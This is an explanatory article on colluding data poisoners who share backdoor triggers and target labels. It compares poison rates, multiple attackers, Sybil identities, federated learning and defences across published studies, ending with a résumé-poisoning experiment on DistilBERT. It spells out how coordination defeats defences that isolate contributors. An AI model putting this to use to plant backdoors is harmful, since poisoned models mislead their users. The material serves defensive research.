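# Colluding data poisoners: shared triggers, shared target labels and multiple identities

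## Poisoned training data, triggers and contributors

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Suppose ten people contribute photographs of road signs to a common dataset, and a carmaker trains a sign recogniser on it. Three of the ten agree to put a yellow sticker on some of their stop signs and label those photographs "speed limit". Their other photographs have no sticker and are labelled correctly. The dataset then contains many plain stop signs with the right label and a few stickered ones labelled "speed limit". A model that classifies plain stop signs correctly and stickered ones as speed limit signs fits both groups, and training tends to produce such a model.

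That exception is a backdoor, a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's answer when a certain pattern is present and behave normally otherwise. The pattern is the trigger (here the sticker, in other attacks a few pixels or some words), and the attacker's answer is the target label (here "speed limit"). A contributor is any identity that supplies training data or model updates, such as a user, a client device, a website or a vendor. Colluders are contributors who agree in advance on the trigger, the target label or both.

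Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built this backdoor with a single attacker. They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), superimposed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on stop signs, and changed the labels to speed limit. The three resulting models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unaltered photographs their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject them. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the yellow-square model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. But the attacker in this experiment trained the model and controlled all of the data. The experiment shows that a network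 can learn the backdoor from stickers and false labels, but not how well it learns the backdoor when the false labels come from a few contributors among many.

The figures above 90% are attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) used ten-class image sets, where random guessing on triggered images gives a success rate of about 10%, so a reported 12% on such a task means the backdoor has almost no effect.

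Two similar attacks are easy to confuse with the sticker case. The first is triggerless poisoning, which *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) separates from backdoors. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen image and adds nothing to that image at test time, whereas a backdoor applies to any image with the trigger on it. The second is a backdoor that uses correctly labelled training images. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The trained model still returns the target label when the trigger appears on other images.

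### The poison rate of a contribution and of the pool

A poison rate is the share of a dataset's examples that are poisoned, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it refers to. Suppose each of the ten contributors supplies 1,000 photographs, and each of the three colluders puts the sticker and the false label on 100 of theirs.

| What is counted | Poisoned | Out of | Poison rate |
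|---|---|---|---|
| One colluder, within that contribution | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One colluder, within the whole pool | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| All three colluders, within the whole pool | 300 | 10,000 | 3% |

Datta and Shadbolt write the first of these rates as p and call the second the real poison rate, ρ. For N attackers with equal shares,

ρ = (1 − V_d) × (1/N) × p,

where V_d is the fraction of the pool that the defender holds. With the seven honest contributors counted on the defender's side, the road-sign case gives 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.01, the 1% in the table.

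The third rate matches a definition in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), which adds up the poisoned samples for every trigger, regardless of who contributed them, and divides by the size of the dataset. If the three colluders use the same sticker, the sum has one term and all 300 photographs train the model on the same rule. If each colluder used a different sticker, the pool's poison rate would still be 3%, but only 100 photographs would train the model on each rule.

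Colluders who agree on a trigger and label can also each poison a smaller share of their contribution. Six of the ten contributors could poison 50 photographs each, or 5% of what each supplies, and the pool would again contain 300 photographs with the same sticker and label. A check for contributions with an unusual proportion of odd images would find fewer of them in each.

Published poison rates also need care, because some are fractions of the whole training set and others are fractions of each attacker's contribution. Gu and colleagues report that their attack on handwritten digits succeeds when backdoored images make up only 10% of the whole training set. Datta and Shadbolt's base case for their experiments on cooperation has five attackers, a defender with a tenth of the pool, and a poison rate of p = 0.55 within each attacker's contribution. Each attacker's poison then makes up 9.9%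 of the pool, and the five together account for nearly half of it. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the defender 40% of the pool and divides the other 60% equally among the attackers, normally with a poison rate of 0.2 within each contribution. With five attackers, that comes to 2.4% of the pool each and 12% in all.

In the second study, the single "poison rate" setting also fixes how large a region of the image the trigger may occupy and how densely the trigger fills it, so raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.9 produces both more poisoned images and a much more conspicuous trigger. In both set-ups, everyone except the defender is an attacker, which is very different from having three bad contributors among ten.

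### How contributions reach the model

In the road-sign case, the contributors supply the photographs themselves. The collector then usually merges everything into one dataset and trains on it, losing the record of who supplied what. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, propose that the collector instead keep a tag on each example linking it to its contributor, possibly under a pseudonym. They note that image databases commonly carry such tags already.

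In federated learning, clients keep their data and share model updates instead. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Google's phone keyboard, which needs text that people would not want to upload. In the version with a central server, training goes in rounds. The server sends out the current parameters, each client uses its own data to compute how they should change, and the server combines the changes and starts the next round. If the ten road-sign contributors were fleets of cars, the server would receive ten sets of numbers and no photographs, so nobody running the server could look for stickers.

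In federated learning, a client can poison its local examples and then compute its update normally, which is still data poisoning, or it can tamper with the update directly, which Guo and colleagues call model poisoning. Colluders can use the same trigger and target label under either method, but a server that receives only updates cannot use a defence that inspects training images.

### Who is behind the contributions

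Papers on "multiple attackers" cover cases that differ in how many people are involved and whether they have a common plan.

| Situation | People | Contributor identities | Common plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | One | One | Not needed |
| Attackers with different aims | Several | One each | No |
| Separate people who collude | Several | One each | Yes |
| One person with Sybil identities | One | Several | Yes |

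*Wicked Oddities* covers a lone attacker who is one of several data suppliers and is responsible for a single class. This might happen when a plant-identification dataset gets its images of each species from the region where it grows. Any resulting backdoor depends on that supplier's images. Most backdoor research also deals with a lone attacker, even when the dataset has many sources.

Attackers with different aims act separately and may not know of one another. Datta and colleagues gave each attacker a randomly generated trigger so that the patterns would not coincide, and found that the attackers lowered one another's success rates. Dawson and colleagues also allow for several adversaries with conflicting objectives attacking the same defender at once. Results about such attackers do not apply to colluders, who have arranged not to conflict.

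Separate people who collude each hold a genuine identity and agree on a plan beforehand. Sybil identities are several contributor identities controlled by one attacker, who can make them all behave alike or give them different roles. The two situations can be identical for the training algorithm, since the same 300 stickered photographs under the same contributor tags produce the same dataset whether three people or one sent them. They differ in what the attack requires. One person with three accounts needs nobody's cooperation and cannot be betrayed, but a strict identity check that three real people would pass may stop two of the accounts.

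The number of adversaries cannot be inferred from the number of different triggers in a dataset. A single adversary can plant several triggers, which is why *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* avoids the name "multi-adversary attack". Many colluders may also leave only one trigger.

### What colluders can share

Datta and Shadbolt define cooperation as sharing the settings for making poisoned inputs, the choice of target label, or both. For backdoors in general, there are four possibilities.

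- The trigger alone. Everyone uses the yellow sticker, but one colluder labels the stickered stop signs "speed limit" and another labels them "warning". The training data then contradict themselves about what the sticker means.
- The target label alone. One colluder uses a yellow sticker and another a flower, and both want "speed limit".
- Both. Every colluder's poisoned photographs are examples of the same rule.
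- Pieces of one trigger. Each colluder plants a part of the pattern, and the attacker presents the whole pattern to the finished model.

A shared target label is weak evidence of collusion. In one experiment by Datta and colleagues, every attacker tries to make the model output "bird", each with a different trigger. The researchers treat these attackers as non-colluding because the attackers share only the target class. A shared trigger is harder to explain as coincidence if it is a random pattern of pixels, but two strangers might well independently choose a plain yellow square in the corner.

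If an attack leaves the labels correct, a supplier of only one class, as in *Wicked Oddities*, can target only that class. Two such suppliers with different classes could therefore agree on a trigger but not on a target label, unless one of them submitted false labels.

### The assumption behind isolating a contributor

Isolating a contributor means removing that contributor's data or updates, or limiting their effect to one model among several. Both measures rest on the assumption that each backdoor depends on one contributor.

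Dawson and colleagues state the assumption openly. For each contributor they train a separate model on that contributor's photographs with labels and everybody else's photographs without labels. A stickered stop sign therefore reaches all the models, but the false label reaches only one, and the others can outvote it. They justify this by saying that the false label does not occur in any other contributor's labelled data. They can hardly mean this literally, since it would rule out anyone else submitting a speed-limit sign. The argument holds only if nobody else has paired this sticker with this label, and colluders do exactly that. In the road-sign case, three of the ten models would learn the backdoor instead of one. The other seven would still win a simple majority vote if they all classified the sign correctly, but the protection would then depend on the number of colluders and no longer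 on keeping each contributor's labels separate.

Removing a contributor's data runs into the same difficulty. Datta and colleagues propose agent indexing, in which the defender keeps several models and answers each query with one trained without the data of the contributor who is asking. Against a lone attacker, this removes every poisoned example that matters. But if one of the three road-sign colluders sends the query, the chosen model was still trained on 200 stickered photographs out of 9,000, a poison rate of 2.2% compared with 3% in the full pool. The backdoor has lost only a third of its examples, though experiments would have to show how often the attack still succeeds at 2.2%.

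*On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (2021) makes a weaker assumption, that at most k of n users are attackers. It describes schemes that, under this assumption, can detect an attack, recover the right label or identify the attackers. Such a scheme can allow for colluders if k is large enough, but k is a limit on users, so one person with four accounts counts as four attackers.

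Datta and colleagues cite a series of federated learning studies in which malicious parties can collude to implant a backdoor in the final model. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) leave that case out of their framework for collusion across machine learning as a whole. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), they define collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries carry out one attack and use its outcome to improve another. They cover two forms. In one, somebody poisons the training data so that an accomplice can attack the finished model more easily, for instance to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In the other, all the adversaries act after training. For example, one copies the model and another uses the copy to infer private facts about the data. Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers on the first form and 12 on the second. When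 they extend the framework beyond two adversaries, they add more attackers who act after training, either side by side or in a chain, but never a second poisoner. The three road-sign contributors do not fit the definition, because they carry out a single attack together and none of them builds on the outcome of another's attack.

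## What changes in the model when attackers agree on a trigger and a target label

Suppose the three road-sign colluders agree on the yellow sticker but not on the label. Each contributes 100 photographs of stop signs with the sticker. One labels them "speed limit", another "warning" and the third "yield". The dataset now holds 300 similar photographs split among three labels, and no model can fit all three.

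Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is −log q for each training example, where q is the probability the model gives to that example's label. If the three colluders use different labels and the model cannot tell their photographs apart, it minimises total loss by giving each label a probability of one third. The model outputs only one label, so it predicts whichever is slightly ahead on nearly every stickered sign, and the other two colluders' attacks almost always fail. If all three colluders use the label "speed limit", the loss is lowest when that label's probability is close to 1, and all three attacks work.

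Triggers that are similar but not identical have an intermediate effect. A network could learn separate rules for a yellow sticker and a yellow flower, but networks generalise from a pattern to others like it. Photographs that train the network to label stickered signs "speed limit" therefore also make it more likely to give flowered signs that label. This helps a colluder who uses the flower and wants "speed limit", and hurts one who uses it and wants "warning".

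Datta and Shadbolt put the competition in terms of total loss. In their simplified picture, training accepts a change φ to the model's parameters θ only if

L_clean(θ + φ) + Σ L_i(θ + φ) < L_clean(θ) + Σ L_i(θ),

where L_clean is the loss on unpoisoned examples, L_i is the loss on attacker i's poisoned examples, and the sums run over all attackers. Nothing in the condition protects any one attacker. Training will accept a change that ruins one backdoor if it lowers the other losses by more. When the attackers share a target label, a change that lowers one L_i tends to lower the rest too.

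They also argue that as the number of attackers grows without limit, the label the model gives a triggered image becomes uniformly random, so an attack succeeds 10% of the time with ten classes. They treat the growing collection of triggers as random noise. This argument doesn't apply when all the attackers want the same label, as the paper's experiments show.

### Five attackers and a hundred attackers

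The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, deer and ships, and ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. Each attacker had their own random trigger, which included each pixel with probability ε. The trigger replaced those pixels with random colours, using the same pixels and colours on every image that attacker poisoned. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so ε = 0.15 changes about 154 of them, 0.55 about 563 and 0.95 about 973.

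Datta and Shadbolt set the amount of poison per attacker based on the largest group and then held it constant. Their results tables therefore list 0.5% of the pool per attacker, or about 300 images, for both five attackers and a hundred. Five attackers together poisoned 2.5% of the pool, and a hundred poisoned half of it. The formula for the real poison rate would instead give each of five attackers 9.9%.

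With a hundred attackers and ε = 0.55, the mean success rate was 20.4% when twenty attackers aimed at each of five labels, only about ten points above random guessing. It rose to 30.8% when forty attackers chose "deer" and the other sixty split evenly among three labels, and to 99.8% when all hundred chose "deer".

The results for five attackers depend heavily on trigger density. Each mean below is the average of the five attackers' success rates. Cosine distance measures how different two triggers are, from 0 for patterns that differ at most in overall brightness to 1 for patterns with nothing in common.

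| Trigger density ε | Cosine distance from the first attacker's trigger | Five different labels | Two attackers share a label | All five share a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 14.6% | 17.5% | 38.2% |
| 0.55 | 0.57 to 0.60 | 6.6% | 20.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.28 to 0.29 | 31.3% | 19.4% | 98.4% |

Success rates varied widely between individual attackers, which the averages don't show. At ε = 0.95 with five different labels, the individual rates were 75.9%, 18.6%, 0.2%, 61.7% and 0.0%, much like the results for the stickered signs, where one label accounts for nearly all the predictions. Partial agreement did not reliably help the attackers who shared a label. At ε = 0.55, the two who chose "deer" had success rates of 16.4% and 8.3%, while an attacker who alone chose "bird" reached 62.2%.

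Dense random triggers overlap, which is probably why a shared label helped so much more at 0.55 and 0.95 than at 0.15. Datta and Shadbolt suggest that the attackers share a sub-pattern that the model picks up. With the hundred attackers, the explanation may be even simpler. Half of the pool consisted of images covered in coloured noise and labelled "deer", so a model could do very well by labelling any noisy image "deer", without learning any individual attacker's trigger. The paper doesn't report testing the model on a random pattern that nobody had planted, which would settle this. If this explanation is right, the attackers had in effect agreed on a trigger as well as a label.

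Even when the backdoor failed, the noise still caused mistakes, though not the ones the attackers wanted. With five different labels at ε = 0.55, the model recognised the real object in only 12% to 15% of triggered images.

### Is it the labels, or a lack of room in the network?

Datta and Shadbolt conclude that a network's failure to learn many backdoors does not depend on its capacity. They tried architectures from 15,722 parameters up to about 129 million, and with only five attackers the mean success rate fell below 40% in all of them. They regard conflicting labels on overlapping triggers as the main cause.

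The drop also appeared on other datasets when attackers chose their targets at random. Success fell from 89.8% for a lone attacker to a mean of 12.1% for a hundred attackers on CIFAR-10, from 98.1% to 12.3% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), from 100% to 27.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 100% to 12.6% on STL-10 (larger photographs of objects). When all the attackers raised their poison rates together, the distribution of success among them changed but their collective success rate did not.

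The weights give weaker evidence. In the smallest network, the weights learned with 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers were close to one another but far from those learned with one. Datta and Shadbolt take this to mean that the network does not add a new backdoor for every new attacker. They did not repeat the comparison for attackers who shared a label.

### Triggers built to be dissimilar

If similar triggers cause the conflict, attackers might try to make theirs as different as possible. Datta and Shadbolt tested this with a second family of triggers, whose cosine distances were close to 1. These triggers did badly under every arrangement. Five attackers with different labels averaged between 10.0% and 10.5%, depending on density, and five with a shared label averaged between 11.3% and 14.8%. A hundred attackers reached 10.0% with five labels and 23.8% with one, far below the 99.8% for random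 triggers.

The dissimilar triggers also seem to have been much fainter than the random ones, so the experiment can't establish that a shared label works only when triggers overlap. The published formula multiplies the trigger, pixel by pixel, by the entries of a random orthogonal matrix. For a 32-by-32 image, those entries have a typical size of 1/√32, or about 0.18, so if the code follows the formula, the pattern covers the image at less than a fifth of its original strength. The accuracy figures also suggest that the dissimilar triggers were fainter, since the model still recognised the real object in 55% to 60% of images with a dissimilar trigger, against 30% at most with a random one. Datta and Shadbolt report checking that the random triggers worked for a lone attacker, but report no such check for the dissimilar ones.

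### What a defence does to the agreement

In backdoor adversarial training, the defender adds its own triggers to training data but keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore such patterns. Datta and Shadbolt had the defender use twenty random triggers on half of its data. Against five attackers with random triggers at ε = 0.55, the means changed as follows.

| Labels | No defence | Backdoor adversarial training |
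|---|---|---|
| Five different labels | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| Two attackers share a label | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| All five share a label | 93.7% | 27.4% |

The defence removed most of the attackers' gain from agreeing, though one of the five still succeeded 51.7% of the time. It also more than doubled the mean success rate of attackers who disagreed, plausibly because weakening every trigger also weakened the interference between them. With dissimilar triggers and a shared label, the mean success rate fell from 14.8% to 8.8%.

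Datta and Shadbolt then treat the results as a game in which the attackers' payoff is their mean success rate as a percentage, and the defender's is 100 minus that percentage. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

| Attackers' strategy | Payoffs with no defence (attackers, defender) | Payoffs with the defence (attackers, defender) |
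|---|---|---|
| No shared labels | 8.6, 91.4 | 12.3, 87.7 |
| All share a label | 54.2, 45.8 | 18.1, 81.9 |
| Random triggers | 40.3, 59.7 | 20.3, 79.7 |
| Dissimilar triggers | 12.2, 87.8 | 8.8, 91.2 |

The paper places the approximate equilibrium at (20.3, 79.7), where the attackers use random triggers and the defender uses the defence, and concludes that the attackers then expect to do better without coordinating labels. That conclusion depends on how the paper averages its results. The 18.1 for a shared label is the mean of a good result with random triggers (27.4) and a poor one with dissimilar triggers (8.8). The 20.3 for random triggers averages over all three label arrangements, including the shared one. Attackers who use random triggers should therefore share a label, because they get 27.4% by sharing and 15.4% by not sharing.

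The paper acknowledges that attackers who coordinate both the trigger and the target label can reach (27.4, 72.6). In the paper's table, that outcome is itself an equilibrium, because no other arrangement in the experiments gives the attackers more against the defence, and dropping the defence would raise their success rate to 93.7%. The table also has an exception to the paper's claim that defending is the defender's dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the attackers do. Against attackers with no shared labels, the defender scores 91.4 without the defence and 87.7 with it.

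Datta and Shadbolt also tried data augmentation and two methods that remove suspicious training examples. Some defences raised the attackers' collective success rate, and the researchers warn that existing defences become less effective as the number of attackers grows. The warning does not apply to colluders, because the attackers in those tests chose their labels at random.

### When the trigger is identical too

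The attackers in these experiments shared a target label but never used identical triggers. Datta and Shadbolt leave out identical triggers because they expect that case to approximate an attack by one person. They consider it a weak form of cooperation because defences against single attackers exist, all the attackers must want the same misclassification, and each must reveal information that another could use against them.

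Once the data is merged, an attack by the three road-sign colluders is exactly equivalent to an attack by one person, who could have supplied the same 300 photographs. A defence that examines the images or the finished model without regard to contributors therefore faces an ordinary single attack with three times the poison that each colluder supplied. This equivalence does not help defences that isolate contributors.

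An identical trigger also removes one reason for attackers to betray each other. Datta and colleagues tested five attackers who shared the target label "bird" but used different triggers. When one attacker doubled its poison-rate setting, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, and the other four ended between 1.3% and 9.2%. If all five had used the same trigger, the additional images would have strengthened the backdoor for everyone.

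### The earlier finding that attackers on one class dilute each other

The 2021 study seems to contradict the 2022 one. As Datta and colleagues added attackers with the target label "bird" on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell with each addition until the fifth attacker, when it levelled off. The rate was 85.0% for one attacker, 45.3% and 49.4% for two, 21.6% to 38.3% for three, 11.6% to 14.1% for four, and 3.3% to 18.3% for five. Datta and colleagues explain that each new trigger joins the features the model associates with birds, which makes the other triggers less distinctive.

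Part of the contradiction arises because the figures make different comparisons. The 2021 figures compare several attackers with one, whereas the 2022 figures keep the number of attackers fixed and compare shared with different labels. Datta and colleagues also made the second comparison, and attackers did better on average with a shared label every time.

| Dataset and number of attackers | Mean success, shared label | Mean success, different labels |
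|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| MNIST, four | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two | 52.5% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, four | 48.5% | 19.7% |

Both studies found that agreement helps attackers. That leaves the question of why it restored their success almost completely in the 2022 study but only partly in the 2021 study.

The most likely reason is that the triggers were small. At the 2021 study's usual setting of 0.2, the trigger filled a fifth of a bounded region of the image. That is roughly 8 of the image's 1,024 pixels if the region spans a fifth of each side, or 41 if it covers a fifth of the area. Two such patterns in random places will seldom have much in common, so each attacker has to teach the model a separate rule and gains little from the others' examples. The 2022 results at ε = 0.15, the sparsest setting, show the same tendency.

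The 2021 design also gave each attacker less poison as more attackers joined, from 12% of the pool for a lone attacker to 2.4% for each of five. Some of the decline from one attacker to five may therefore come from each attacker having fewer poisoned examples. But this can't explain the gap between the studies, because 2.4% is almost five times each attacker's share in the 2022 study.

One result does not fit any of this. When all five of the 2021 attackers raised the setting to 0.9, their triggers filled most of the image, and such images labelled "bird" made up 54% of the pool. The 2022 evidence suggests the model should have classified nearly every triggered image as a bird, but the measured success rates were between 6.7% and 8.3%, below chance. Datta and colleagues call this mutually assured destruction, but neither small triggers nor a shortage of poisoned images can explain it.

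The 2021 figures are also inconsistent. Four attackers targeting "bird" with a setting of 0.2 averaged 13.1% in the experiment that added attackers one at a time and 48.5% in the experiment on labels, although the stated conditions are the same. The paper explains neither discrepancy. Its finding that shared labels work better than different ones holds across four comparisons and agrees with later work, but its estimates of how much attackers weaken each other's attacks deserve little weight.

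Datta and colleagues used the dilution as the basis for a defence called agent augmentation. The defender invents attackers, gives each a random trigger, and adds the triggers to its own images without changing the labels. This is very close to the adversarial training in the 2022 study. They compared it with agent indexing, which leaves out the asker's data, and with CutMix, a standard augmentation method that pastes pieces of one image into another. The table shows mean attack success on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

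| Defence | One attacker | Five attackers | A hundred attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% (92.6%) | 22.3% (88.6%) | 9.3% (74.5%) |
| CutMix | 45.8% (84.5%) | 17.8% (82.0%) | 7.8% (72.7%) |
| Agent augmentation | 7.4% (78.9%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 3.1% (71.0%) |
| Agent indexing | 4.5% (87.6%) | 3.7% (89.4%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

Agent augmentation blocks the attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points or more when there are few attackers. Agent indexing appears to block attacks better and preserve more accuracy. However, none of these attackers colluded, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that indexing would fail if two attackers shared a trigger and target label. The closest evidence for how agent augmentation would perform against colluders is the 2022 result, in which adversarial training reduced the success rate of five attackers with a shared label to 27.4%.

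### Ten triggers in one model

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* shows that a model can hold many backdoors at once, so attackers do not inevitably dilute each other. Its experiments used ten published triggers, including a single changed pixel, a checkerboard patch, a blended image, a slight warping of the picture, and "Dynamic", which computes a new pattern for each image. The parallel version of the attack applied each trigger to its own set of CIFAR-10 images, and the model trained on all the data together. The results are averages over four networks, two of them vision transformers, a newer architecture than the ResNets in the Datta studies.

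The researchers compared three ways of choosing labels. All triggers could have one target; each could have a random target; or every trigger could shift an image to the next class in the list, so that a triggered bird becomes a cat and a triggered cat becomes a deer. (The published formula for random targets draws a label for each image, but success rates as high as those below make sense only if each trigger kept one target.)

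| Poison rate, whole dataset | Per trigger | One shared target | Random targets | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 82.9% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 3.0% |

The next-class rule is harder to learn regardless of who plants it, because the model has to recognise the original object as well as the trigger. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about disagreement between attackers. The gap between shared and random targets is more informative, and at a poison rate of 10% nearly all of that gap comes from two triggers.

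Those two triggers are the checkerboard patch and an adversarially modified version of it. With a shared target, they succeeded 100% and 99.8% of the time. With random targets, they fell to 51.6% and 41.8%, while the other eight triggers averaged 96.3%, close to their 98.1% with a shared target. The two patches' reduced rates add up to a little over 93%, about what would be expected if the model were dividing one pattern between two labels. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* says only that fixed patterns may be easily influenced by other triggers, but its results match the explanation of a conflict between similar patterns more closely than any results in the Datta studies do.

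The same experiment on larger photographs supports this reading. It used twenty classes of photographs from ImageNet and five triggers, without the modified checkerboard. At a 10% poison rate, the average success rate was about 80% with either shared or random targets. At 1%, it was 39% with a shared target and 46% with random ones. Triggers that differ enough seem to gain little from a shared label when each has plenty of examples. On CIFAR-10, the shared label still helped at lower poison rates. At 1%, the eight other triggers averaged 78.7% with a shared target and 70.6% with random ones. At 0.2%, each trigger had about ten images, and Dynamic still reached 90.3% with a shared target, compared with 53.9% with a random one.

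At the lowest poisoning rates, most triggers failed under every labelling scheme. The researchers attribute this to weak triggers rather than interference, but these experiments do not show how each trigger would have performed alone at those rates.

When the triggers were instead introduced one after another, later ones tended to overwrite earlier ones. A ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, after each new trigger. The success rate of the single changed pixel fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the checkerboard was introduced, and to 2.5% after the next trigger. But similar triggers could also revive one another. The checkerboard's success rate had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% once the model learned the Dynamic trigger, which the researchers attribute to similar pixels in the two patterns. This effect, which they call cross-activation, suggests that colluders who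 poison the data at different times could keep a backdoor working with triggers that are similar but not identical.

The hybrid version puts several triggers on the same image, all with one target label. The researchers blended four triggers, and the blend succeeded at least 90% of the time. Two of the triggers, shown alone, had success rates of 96.7% and 45.8% early in training, which later settled at 52.9% and 21.4%. The study presents this as the collusive case, but colluders with separate photographs would each have to apply the whole blend, so they would be sharing one complicated trigger.

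Agreeing on a target can make the attack easier to detect. The detection methods the researchers tested had some success when all ten triggers shared a target and struggled when the targets were random or shifted, though none identified the target correctly. Other defences make use of the interaction between backdoors.

### Attackers with different targets in federated learning

All the measurements so far come from pooled data or from one model trained in stages. Datta and Shadbolt say their attack extends in principle to federated learning, with each attacker controlling different clients, but they did not run that version. They point out that in earlier federated attacks, a single attacker controlled several clients. In one case, the attacker split a trigger into pieces and gave each client a piece. An attacker who controls all the malicious clients has no reason to give them conflicting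 targets.

The simplest kind of federated training should show the same conflict as pooled data. Take a triggered image to which the model assigns a vector of label probabilities p. Training on that image with label y pushes the model's output scores in the direction y − p, where y has a 1 for the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. If two clients submit the same image with labels a and b and the server averages their updates, the combined push is

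(y_a + y_b)/2 − p.

When two clients use the same trigger with different target labels, their combined update on triggered inputs falls to zero once the model gives each label a probability of one half. If both clients use label a, their updates keep raising that label's probability toward 1. This is exact only when each client takes one step from the same parameters before reporting. With many local steps, the clients' updates diverge, and the server's average no longer matches the result of training on the pooled data.

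In federated learning, unlike with merged datasets, it also matters when each attacker takes part. If the server selects only some clients in each round, attackers with different targets may take turns overwriting one another's backdoors, much as the sequential triggers did. Colluders with the same trigger and target would renew the backdoor whenever any of them took part. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* suggests that sequential attacks may suit federated learning for a related reason, though its experiments also used a single, centrally trained model.

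## How a coordinated group's size determines its influence

When colluders share a trigger and a target label, their poisoned examples add up to a single attack. The theory of algorithmic collective action estimates how large a share of the data such an attack needs. The theory describes users of a platform who agree to change the data they supply so that the platform's model will treat them differently. In the simplest plan, every member plants the same signal and attaches the same label, which is mathematically a backdoor with a shared trigger and target label.

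The groups often have legitimate aims, but the same mathematics applies to malicious groups. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) write mainly about freelancers and other gig workers whose platforms use algorithms to rank and control them, and call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In one of their examples, a group of video makers adds an invisible watermark so that the platform will classify their videos as high quality.

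### A guarantee for one group

Suppose each person in a population supplies one example, with features x and label y. A share α of them join the group. Each member adds the trigger to x and changes the label to the target label. The platform then trains on the mixture

P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P₁ that of the group's altered data. The group's success S is its attack success rate on random ordinary examples with the trigger added. Since members alter everything they supply, α is the poison rate of the whole pool, so for the three road-sign colluders it is 3% and not 30%.

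The guarantee depends on three other quantities.

- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already looks triggered. If one ordinary photograph in a thousand has a yellow sticker, ξ is 0.1%.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data contradict the target label. For each triggered-looking example, take the probability of its most likely ordinary label and subtract the probability of the target label. Δ is the largest such difference. If ordinary stickered stop signs always have the label "stop", Δ is 1.
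- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. The classifier must be optimal for some distribution that differs from P by at most ε.

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guarantee as

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Hardt and colleagues corrected the way their analysis depends on ε in an August 2024 revision. For an optimal classifier ε is zero, and the formula reduces to

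S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

The simpler formula comes from comparing two amounts at each triggered photograph x. The group supplies αP₁(x) of the training data in favour of the target label, and ordinary data favour any other label by at most (1 − α)P₀(x)Δ. An optimal classifier gives the target label wherever the first amount is larger, so the attack can fail only where the ratio of the second to the first is at least 1. The chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is never more than its average, so the chance of failure is at most the average of this ratio over triggered photographs, which is at most ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

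The table gives the guaranteed success rate when Δ is 1, the worst case for the group.

| Group's share of the data | ξ = 1% | ξ = 0.1% | ξ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | No guarantee | 0.1% | 90.0% |

A group is guaranteed a success rate of about 90% once it supplies ten times as much data as the ordinary data that contradict it. Colluding therefore helps most when the trigger is fairly common. If 1% of ordinary photographs have a yellow sticker, one road-sign colluder with 1% of the pool is guaranteed a success rate of 1%, while all three together are guaranteed 67.7%. If only 0.1% of ordinary photographs have one, a single colluder is guaranteed 90.1%, and all three together are guaranteed 96.8%.

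Members who cannot change labels can still plant the trigger in examples that already have the target label. Their guarantee also depends on p, a probability that the target label must have for every ordinary example, however unlikely it seems there. For an optimal classifier it is

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ.

With p = 0.1 and ξ = 0.1%, a group of 10% is guaranteed at least 91% success, a group of 1% is guaranteed only 10%, and a group of 0.1% has no guarantee of any success.

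### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested these predictions on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each one showed. Group members inserted a rare dash-like character every 20 words. The researchers then put the character into all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

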